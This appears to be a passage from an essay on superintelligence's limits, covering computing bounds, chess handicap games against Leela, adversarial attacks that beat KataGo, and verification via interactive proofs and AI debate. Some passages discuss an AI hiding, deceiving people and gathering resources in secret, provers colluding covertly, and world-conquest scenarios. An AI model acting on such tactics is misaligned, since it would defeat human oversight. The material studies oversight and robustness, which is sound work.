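Physics limits how fast any machine can compute. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a system's energy limits how quickly it can process information, and his limit comes to about $1.4\times10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated a similar maximum of $5.4\times10^{50}$ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into usable energy.

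Nobody knows how to build anything close to this. If testing a key took a million operations, one kilogram of such a computer could try every 128-bit key in under a microsecond, so the safety of these keys depends on the limits of engineering. Even a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, would need about 80 million years to process one bit for each of the $2^{300}$ histories in the table for the light.

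A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while today's processors complete a few billion cycles. A brain has billions of neurons working at the same time, so this difference doesn't make a computer ten million times faster at thinking. But a well-designed machine could still have a lot of time to think before a person reacted.

Distance reduces this advantage. A signal travelling at the speed of light along the Earth's surface takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the opposite side, and one sent to the Moon takes 1.3 seconds. Suppose a machine on Earth controls a rover on the Moon, and a rock starts to fall towards the rover. The machine sees the rock 1.3 seconds late, and its command takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. An astronaut standing beside the rover could react in about a quarter of a second.

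The machine could put a copy of itself in the rover, but that copy would lack any information the rest of the system had gained in the last 1.3 seconds. A machine spread over a large area must either act on local information or wait for signals from its other parts. "Without delay" can therefore mean at most that the ideal machine adds no delay beyond the time signals take to travel.

### Fast decisions, slow effects

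Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He uses it to argue that speed and numbers could take machines far beyond us even if human reasoning were already close to the best possible. But most of the project's money went into building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, so even if the being finished the physics in a second, it would still have to wait for the factories.

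Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more an agent achieves by being somewhat cleverer when other things limit it too. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and chaotic systems are hard to predict. Laws and people's habits can also delay a plan, and some things are physically impossible. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, partly because a clever agent can find ways around many obstacles over time.

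If steps that faster thinking can't shorten take up a fraction $s$ of a project's time, then even instantaneous thinking speeds up the project by a factor of at most $1/s$. A ten-year project with six years of experiments would still take six years, a speedup of only about 1.7 times. Amodei expects a tenfold acceleration, which is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the present time. The machine would therefore have to shorten the experiments as well as the thinking.

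Amodei argues that this is often possible. Clinical trials, for instance, are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the alternatives. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to detect a drug that raises recovery to 55 percent, but only about 20 for a drug that raises it to 90 percent. A machine that designed better drugs would need smaller trials. But a drug meant to prevent dementia ten years later would still take ten years to test, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the result.

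More recent writers disagree about how much such steps will matter. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay, expect AI to spread slowly because organisations have to change before they can benefit from it. They point out that electricity took decades to raise productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. *The hard problems for superintelligence*, a personal newsletter, lists similar obstacles, such as getting people to take their medicine or give up privileges. It offers examples but no measurements, and accepts that a superhumanly persuasive machine might overcome these obstacles.

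AI research also has slow steps, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. One of their models suggests that it can. The second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, suggests that thinking and computing power are each of little use without the other.

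How long people have to respond therefore depends on what the machine decides to do. If it needs a new factory, they may have months, provided they recognise what is happening. If it only needs to send commands over a computer network, the effects can begin before anyone has read the logs.

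## Whether a weaker mind could outsmart it

People who can't react as fast as the machine might still hope to beat it with a better plan. The case against this rests on four claims: they can't predict what the machine will do, it makes no mistakes they could foresee, it may use causes they have never heard of, and its skill makes up for any advantage they start with. Chess and Go programs provide evidence about the claims on mistakes and skill.

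### Unpredictable moves, predictable wins

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. A spectator who could always work out Deep Blue's next move from the position could play just as well by making those moves herself at another board. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

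Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that we can predict the consequences of such a program's moves better than the moves themselves. Similarly, an ordinary player can't guess the next move of the chess program Stockfish 17 but can easily guess who will win, as the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a program gets stronger, we become surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

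The reasoning about Deep Blue is sound, but it doesn't rule out predicting some of its moves. If Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. The reasoning also applies only to unaided prediction, since anyone with a copy of the program can give it the position and see what it does.

Being unpredictable doesn't make a player hard to beat, either. A grandmaster often can't guess a novice's next move, but doesn't need to in order to win. According to Arbital, a program might baffle people because it searches for strategies in unusual places, yet be less competent than they are. We are confident that Stockfish will win because of its record in games that began on equal terms. We would expect a different result if it started without its queen and rooks, although its moves would be no easier to predict.

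### Mistakes that people can foresee

An efficient agent makes no error that a given observer could systematically predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* compares such an agent to the stock market. Share prices are sometimes badly wrong, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 percent monthly changes in the shares of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken. If a known method worked, traders would already be using it, and their trades would have changed the prices. Similarly, if people can reason their way to foreseeing a superintelligence's error, the machine can follow the same reasoning and correct the error first.

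This rules out many plans for beating it. In some films, the machine loses because it doesn't understand love or self-sacrifice, but an efficient machine could foresee this weakness if the audience can. A plan to trap the machine has the same problem, unless people know something it doesn't, as the owner of the safe did.

Power does not guarantee efficiency. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that investors had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because investors had no way to profit from correcting it.

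In a comment below the entry, a reader tries to derive efficiency from intelligence. Suppose a machine corrects every bias it detects, and predicts its own remaining errors better than people can. If people could predict one of these errors, the machine could too, and would already have corrected it, so people can't predict any error that remains. This conclusion follows only if the machine is better than people at predicting its own errors. That assumption holds for the ideal problem-solver when people have no extra information. A real system might be much better than people at a task and still worse than they are at detecting its own mistakes, as the Go programs discussed below were.

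The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises a different objection in his comment on the same entry. He agrees that many interesting conclusions follow if a machine is smarter than people in every way, but says that this is "not a necessary condition for almost anything". Most discussions concern systems that are smarter in only some ways. In his view, when a system becomes smarter in every way, this changes how hard it is for humans to do anything useful, but it doesn't fundamentally change the safety problem or the economic value of AI. He adds that assuming a machine is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

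The reply to Christiano is that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that the concept gives a short answer to people who predict that a clever machine will do something obviously foolish. The reply includes the concession that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

Christiano is right that a machine doesn't have to be efficient to be dangerous, because it can make foreseeable mistakes and still do great harm. A program that plays checkers badly might be very good at emptying bank accounts. But whether people could outsmart a machine does depend on efficiency. If it is not efficient relative to them, it has at least one flaw they can recognise, and whether they can outsmart it depends on whether that flaw matters in the contest they are in.

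### Causes that people don't know about

Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water through it. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing this person a sketch of an air conditioner, which compresses a fluid so that it gives off heat outdoors, then lets it expand and absorb heat indoors. Without knowing how pressure affects temperature, the person would have no reason to expect the device to cool anything. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases like this, where an agent has a winning strategy that its opponents would not recognise as one even if they saw it in advance.

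How likely such a machine is to surprise us depends on the subject. Chemists know enough to be confident that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Psychologists know much less about what might change a person's mind, so a surprising method of persuasion is more plausible. The history of technology also gives some reason to expect surprises, since people in the 11th century had brains like ours and still could not have foreseen air conditioning.

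In tic-tac-toe, people can list everything that might happen. Chess is too large for that, but its rules contain no undiscovered causes. Results from board games therefore can't show whether a superintelligence would find new causes. They are better evidence about how much skill can achieve when both sides know the rules and one side starts far behind.

### Chess at a disadvantage

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the physicist titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. When Stockfish started without a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. With a queen's advantage, he could beat it. He concluded that a player with a large enough head start can defeat a vastly better one.

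Critics replied that the experiment tested the wrong program. Stockfish chooses the moves that do best against strong replies. In a hopeless position, every move loses against such replies, so Stockfish avoids risky traps that would fool an amateur. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* compared this to an AI that doesn't send a dangerous recipe to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is.

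Programmers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to play with missing pieces. They trained special networks for these games, including one that practised against a model of strong human players. The resulting programs keep the position complicated and avoid even exchanges. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs them, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that a player who is one point of material behind is better off with 8 points against 9 than with 4 against 5.

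The table gives some of their results. Each player has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz and an hour or more in classical chess.

| Leela starts without | Human opponents | Format | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang | Mostly blitz | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | Behind 3–4 with one game left |
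| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 17 players, from club level to international master | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, when the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn match |

Nakamura is one of the strongest players in the world. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes Liang's match. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games played with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. He won one of the other four games and drew three. The score in Benjamin's match comes from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

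In the most recent result, from March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela playing without its queen and its opponent without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Xiong won the prize, and he had a losing score on his first day. The next best player scored 25–32.

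### What the handicap measures

Chess ratings make these results easier to compare. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the expected share of the points is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Leela scored about 75 percent without a rook against the top-50 grandmasters, whose average rating was 2714. That score corresponds to a lead of 195 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2909 with a full set of pieces. In the classical games, it scored 71 percent against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a performance rating of 2321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes the drop of nearly 600 points mainly to the humans' extra thinking time. It estimates that, in classical chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even with a rook's advantage and a player rated about 2600 would break even with a knight's.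 These estimates are rough because many of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably stronger than their ratings.

A player with an extra rook should win if they make no serious mistakes. Leela overcomes the handicap because people make such mistakes. In Jerusalem, no human won a rook-odds game with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent.

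We can describe this with a simple model. Let $A$ be the human's starting advantage in pawns, and let $e$ be how much more the human gives away per move than the program does. After $n$ moves the remaining advantage is

$$A-ne.$$

Kaufman values the missing rook at about four pawns at the start of a game. If the human gives away an extra 0.1 pawns per move, the advantage is gone after 40 moves. If more thinking time reduces the loss to 0.05 pawns per move, the advantage lasts for 80. Real errors are less regular, and Kaufman describes games in which the advantage shrinks slowly until one serious mistake almost cancels it. But this arithmetic shows why the weaker player should exchange pieces and simplify the position, which makes errors less likely and shortens the game. In the queen-for-knight games, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave the human many chances to go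 wrong.

The developer of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, describes a similar pattern in a comment on titotal's post. In some of KataGo's practice games, one side searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides know this. The stronger side learns to seek positions where mistakes are likely, and the weaker side to prefer simple ones.

Chess handicaps therefore measure how much advantage a particular group of people needs to offset its mistakes against a given program at a given speed of play. They don't measure the limit of what any intelligence could do, because a better program might overcome larger handicaps. But even the ideal problem-solver would lose from a losing position against someone who made no mistakes.

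Small changes can matter too. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports that when Leela started blitz games without a queen, its opponents needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even if Leela moved first, but only 2607 if they moved first, a difference of 160 points.

### Contests without a fixed board

A chess handicap, such as a missing rook, is meaningful because the players agree on the pieces, the moves and what counts as winning. Outside a game, both sides can change these, so nobody can convert a missing rook into a number of soldiers or factories.

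Speed matters more when opponents don't have to take turns. In chess, a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still makes only one move for each of the opponent's. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* points out that in the real world it could make a thousand moves in the time its opponent takes to make one.

A chess player must also start with whatever pieces the organisers provide. Another commenter suggests that a clever agent with few resources would avoid an open fight. It could cooperate, form alliances, hide, deceive people, or gather resources in secret until it was strong enough. Anyone who pictures the machine declaring war on the world's armies from a single server is assuming that it would choose worse than an ordinary person in its place.

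A machine that can't win within the rules may act outside them, as in the earlier example of sabotage at tic-tac-toe. In an emergency, people can also change the rules, including those an attacker has planned around. One commenter cites Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's plan to damage the British economy with forged banknotes, as a sign that human institutions are fragile and that an inhuman opponent could easily bring them down. Another replies that a government could use tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances and then issue a more secure note. People could also use force, and titotal argues that a machine can't easily outthink a missile heading for its server farm at 800 kilometres an hour.

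So the lack of a fixed board doesn't always favour the machine. It gives the cleverer side more options, but it also lets the side with more resources use them in ways that no game allows. We can't tell from the chess results which effect is larger.

### How simple attacks beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

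Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. While choosing a move, it could also query the copy's network to see how KataGo was likely to reply. Vingean unpredictability didn't protect KataGo, because the program could predict KataGo's likely replies without being equally good at Go.

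The first attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the ring. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the restricted KataGo without search. It also won 97 percent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version with 4,096 visits, at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

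The attacker was not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it. In most of the games the attacker won, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones.

People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo's head start and far greater average skill could not make up for an error that cost it so much of the board.

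KataGo's developer began repairing the flaw in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions with rings. Later versions almost always beat the original attacker. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47 percent of games against a repaired version that used 4,096 search visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's practice with ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns adapting to each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

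| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring practice, December 2023 version | Exploits a "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring practice, December 2023 version | Captures a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring practice, May 2024 version | Captures a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the training | 65,536 | 42% |
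| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Captures a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. Against the December 2023 version, the win rate of the ring attack fell from 65 to 27 percent when KataGo's search rose to 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. It is also fairly easy to protect a program against an attack that doesn't change. But each new attack uses a slightly different ring, and the program doesn't recognise that the same defence works, which a human sees at once.

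Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but their own transformer failed, which suggests that a new type of network won't be enough by itself.

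### Why an optimal player would be safe

These studies show that a superhuman player can be beaten. They also show that part of the reply to Christiano is wrong, namely the claim that a program must be efficient at chess to be superhuman at it. KataGo was superhuman at Go, yet an expert could predict that it would misjudge a ring of stones.

An optimal player would not have this weakness. Count a win as $1$ and a loss as $-1$, and let $v$ be the best result that Black can guarantee from the normal starting position. An optimal player gets at least $v$ as Black and at least $-v$ as White, whatever the opponent does. Over one game with each colour, its total is at least

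$$v+(-v)=0.$$

No opponent can expect to beat an optimal player in a match where each side plays each colour equally often. KataGo lost 97 percent of its games to the ring attack, so it was nowhere near optimal. Wang and colleagues had expected it to have some weakness, because optimal play in a game as large as Go is far beyond any computer.

The attackers also had help that people might not have against a superintelligence. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before their program found it. The program used about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training, and it practised against a copy that never learned from its defeats. To use the same method against another system, people would need a copy they could test safely and often, and the original would have to keep the flaw long enough for them to exploit it.

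### Hoel's no-win situations

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that some situations are hopeless for any intelligence. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he grants that somebody might build a machine a hundred times smarter than people at everything. He then imagines it playing chess with only a king and pawns against a full set. Hoel, who says he is not a practised player, expects he could beat it easily by exchanging pieces until it had nothing left.

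His next example is StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies at the same time. He suggests that a great human player with a 30-second head start would probably win consistently. He then imagines a game called "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent must defeat every nation. He compares the machine's position to starting StarCraft with a single worker when the opponent's bases already cover the map, and adds that the machine can't even predict next week's weather.

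Hoel is right that some positions are hopeless, but he underestimates how large an advantage people may need. He writes that ordinary humans can often win thanks to luck or "small asymmetries", but in the Leela games, an extra rook was not enough for most of the world's best players at blitz. Hoel doesn't test his StarCraft claim, so we can't tell whether 30 seconds would be enough.

The comparison with world conquest depends on how the contest begins. In Hoel's version, the machine is alone and humanity already treats it as an enemy. One reader replies that people might voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI until they depended on it as much as they now depend on electricity, like a StarCraft player with all the bases giving them away. Another reader points out that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast, which is how the couple with the marquee solved their problem.

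The same reader notices that Hoel denies only that a machine could win "consistently". If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the machine wouldn't win consistently, but 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. If people shut the machine down after a failed attempt, it would get only one attempt. Hoel's argument is therefore strongest when people can recognise an attempt and prevent another.

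This reader also doubts that a machine would want to conquer the world, because staying alive is easier and less risky. That may be true of some machines, but Hoel's argument is about what machines could do, not what they would want.

### When the weaker side can win

Nobody can outsmart the ideal problem-solver in the strict sense, because no opponent with the same information and means could choose better. A weaker mind could still beat it, or at least avoid losing, under certain conditions.

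A weaker mind can win from a strong enough position if it can avoid losing its advantage. This takes some skill, but usually much less than winning from an equal start. The weaker side should keep the contest short and simple, as the human players did when they exchanged pieces against Leela. It should also avoid giving the machine time to gather more resources, since a lead that looks decisive may not last.

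Randomness helps the weaker side in two ways. Choosing unpredictably can deny the machine any advantage, as flipping a fair coin does in matching pennies, though this only lets the human break even. Luck can also produce an outright win, but this is less likely over many rounds, so the weaker side should prefer a single round. A player with a 40 percent chance of winning each round has only about a 2 percent chance of winning most of 101 rounds.

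A weaker mind can outsmart a machine that is superhuman but not ideal if it knows of a flaw in the machine's play. An ideal machine has no such flaw, so the closest substitute is private information, such as the code to a safe or the location of a trap. The machine will allow for the possibility that people are hiding something, and it may choose a cautious plan that works whether or not they are. If it has no such plan, it can still lose after making the best choice possible with the information it has.

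In a simple enough contest, the weaker side may be able to play perfectly too. A child can draw with any opponent at tic-tac-toe this way, provided the opponent can act only within the game. Some tasks are also much simpler for one side than for the other. Checking each step of a mathematical proof can be routine, even though finding the proof may take a genius.

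## Checking the answers of a mind stronger than yours

A person can sometimes easily check an answer she couldn't have found herself, as with the factors of 1591, and then she doesn't have to trust the machine that found it. Other answers are harder to check. If the machine's answer is that White can force a win from some chess position, the full winning strategy may be too long for anyone to read.

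Complexity theorists study this problem with their own version of an ideal mind, a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has only polynomial time but can toss coins and ask questions. Their exchange is an interactive proof if an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, while no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

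### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points is not isomorphic to a pair of separate triangles, although every point in both graphs has two lines. With thousands of points, it can be much harder to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every pair.

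If two large graphs are isomorphic, the prover can show this by giving the relabelling. If they are not, it has nothing so simple to show, and the verifier can't try every relabelling, since even 20 points allow about $2.4\times10^{18}$. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way around this. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
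2. She relabels its points at random and sends the shuffled copy to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph that she started from.
4. She compares the answer with her coin and rejects the claim if it is wrong.

If the graphs really are different, the prover can compare the copy with both and will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, every shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the copy carries no information about the coin. The prover then has a one-in-two chance of being right, and its chance of surviving $k$ rounds is

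$$2^{-k}.$$

After 20 rounds, this probability is less than one in a million. Extra intelligence doesn't help the prover, for the same reason that it doesn't help against a fair coin in matching pennies.

The coin has to stay secret, which is difficult. Suppose the verifier's choices come from an ordinary computer program that expands a 32-bit starting number (the seed) into a long list of random-looking digits. There are only about 4.3 billion seeds, so a prover that knows the program can try them all, find the one that produces the copy it received, and work out which graph the verifier chose. If the graphs have 20 points and no symmetries, almost certainly only one seed will fit. The prover can then pass every round even though its claim is false. Against a mind with unlimited computing power, the verifier needs physical randomness, such as real coin tosses.

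### What a single prover can prove

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains all of NP and also many questions about games. For example, a game of Hex never has more moves than the board has cells, so a program can explore every line of play in a small amount of memory, though this may take longer than the age of the universe. A sufficiently powerful prover could therefore convince a patient person that the first player can win from a given Hex position, without showing her the strategy.

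One half of the theorem is fairly easy to prove. A program with polynomial memory can go through all possible exchanges between prover and verifier, one at a time, and use backward induction to calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. That chance determines whether the claim is true, so no problem outside PSPACE can have an interactive proof.

The other half turns logic into arithmetic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The formula $g(x,y)=x+y-xy$ equals 1 if $x$ or $y$ is true and 0 if neither is. The number of ways to make "$x$ or $y$" true is therefore

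$$\sum_{x=0}^{1}\sum_{y=0}^{1}g(x,y)=3.$$

With 100 variables, the sum would have $2^{100}$ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up. Instead, she can check the prover's total one variable at a time.

The prover first adds $g(x,0)$ and $g(x,1)$, leaving $x$ open, which gives $x+1$. This equals 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$, so the total is 3, as claimed. The verifier then picks a random value for $x$, say 10. The expression gives 11, so the prover must now justify the claim that $g(10,0)+g(10,1)=11$. The prover sends $g(10,y)=10-9y$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11. The verifier then picks a random $y$, say 7, for which this expression gives $-53$. She works out $g(10,7)$ herself, also gets $-53$, and accepts.

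Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 4. It needs an expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as $2x+1$, which cannot be the true one. The lines $2x+1$ and $x+1$ meet at only one point, so a random $x$ will almost certainly miss it and leave the prover with another false claim to defend. With $x=10$, that claim is $g(10,0)+g(10,1)=21$. Each false claim leads to another until the verifier calculates a value of $g$ herself and finds that it doesn't match. In the full protocol, both sides work with remainders after division by a large prime $p$, and a lie about two variables goes undetected with probability at most $2/p$.

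The prover must send each expression before it learns the next random number. If the prover had known that the verifier would choose $x=1$, it could have sent the constant 2, which would have passed the first check, because $2+2=4$, and agreed with the true expression at $x=1$. The numbers must therefore be unpredictable beforehand, but the verifier can announce them afterwards.

Shamir extended the method to statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is". A claim that a player can force a win has this form: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on.

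The protection against lies holds however clever the prover is, but the guarantee that true claims will succeed depends on the prover's ability, because a real machine can prove only what it can work out.

### Questioning two provers separately

A verifier can check more if she questions two provers who can't communicate, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. Suppose two provers claim that a map with 100 borders can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. If the verifier asked a single prover for the colours on either side of one border at a time, it could make up two different colours each time.

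With two provers, she picks a border at random, asks the first prover for the colours of both countries, and asks the second for the colour of just one, again picked at random. She rejects the claim if the first prover's two colours are the same or the provers disagree. If no valid colouring exists, the second prover's possible answers must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, so it contradicts the second prover about at least one of the countries. She therefore catches the lie with probability at least

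$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac12=\frac{1}{200}$$

in each round. The provers' chance of surviving 2,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000.

For a map this small she could have asked to see the colouring. The method matters when a solution is too long to read. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that two provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, a class that allows solutions of exponential length. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. In their proof, the provers encode the solution so that any mistake affects a large share of the possible questions, so the verifier can find it without an exponential number of rounds.

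The theorem holds even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of the same AI could serve as the provers. But it fails if they can communicate during the questioning, and two machines cleverer than the verifier might find a way to do so that she hasn't thought of.

### Debate between AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to use two AIs without keeping them apart. One argues for an answer, the other argues against it, and a human judge decides who wins. Each AI is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

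Suppose a judge wants the total of a ledger with a million entries. Debater A gives a figure and debater B disputes it. A then has to state the total for each half of the ledger. If A's original figure is wrong, either the two new totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. B points to a half whose total is wrong, A splits that half in two, and they continue. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single entry, which the judge can look up.

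If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE this way, the same class as with a single prover. This is because a debate is a zero-sum game, and deciding who can force a win in any such game of limited length is a problem in PSPACE. But the judge in a debate doesn't need the algebra, so the last step can be a human judgement that nobody knows how to write as a formula like $g(x,y)$, such as whether a sentence is insulting.

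The original theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and an honest debater might have had to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. With them, the judge can settle a long argument using a fixed number of human judgements, provided that some procedure of polynomial length leads to the answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols with one prover, which would remove the need for an opponent.

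### Obfuscated arguments

In the ledger example, B can find the wrong half because it can add up both halves. But sometimes a debater can tell that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano drew attention to this in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses an example from Barnes in which two debaters, A and B, argue about whether a number is prime. Suppose the number is 1591. If it isn't prime, it must have a factor below 40, because 40 squared is 1600. A says it is prime and supports this with four claims: it has no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 19, none from 20 to 29 and none from 30 to 39. B knows that A is wrong, because dividing $2^{1590}$ by 1591 leaves a remainder of 471, whereas a prime would leave 1. But this test doesn't reveal the factors, so B can't tell which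 of the four claims is false.

Anyone can find the factor 37 with a little patience. For a number with 600 digits, a computer can still run the test quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. If A splits its argument into $q$ claims and B has to guess which one is false, B is right with probability only $1/q$, so the liar usually wins. A doesn't need to know which claim is false either. B could win this debate by explaining the test to the judge, but on other questions there may be no such shortcut.

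In the 2025 paper, by the same three researchers who developed doubly-efficient debate, B instead estimates the probability that each claim is true, and A can challenge an estimate as too high or too low. Suppose A makes 20 claims and B knows that exactly one is false, but not which one. B gives each a probability of 95 percent, and together these estimates imply that one claim is false. If A doesn't know which one it is either, A can't expect to gain by challenging any of them. An honest B can therefore win with about as much computing as A uses.

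This result requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument with a million steps, all of which must be correct, is fragile because B would have to distinguish a probability of 99.9999 percent from certainty. Some true conclusions may have only fragile arguments for them, and then the honest side isn't guaranteed to win.

### Debates with human judges

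When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they had tried it only on a simple image-recognition task. Later experiments used people as judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 84 percent of the time when two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate.

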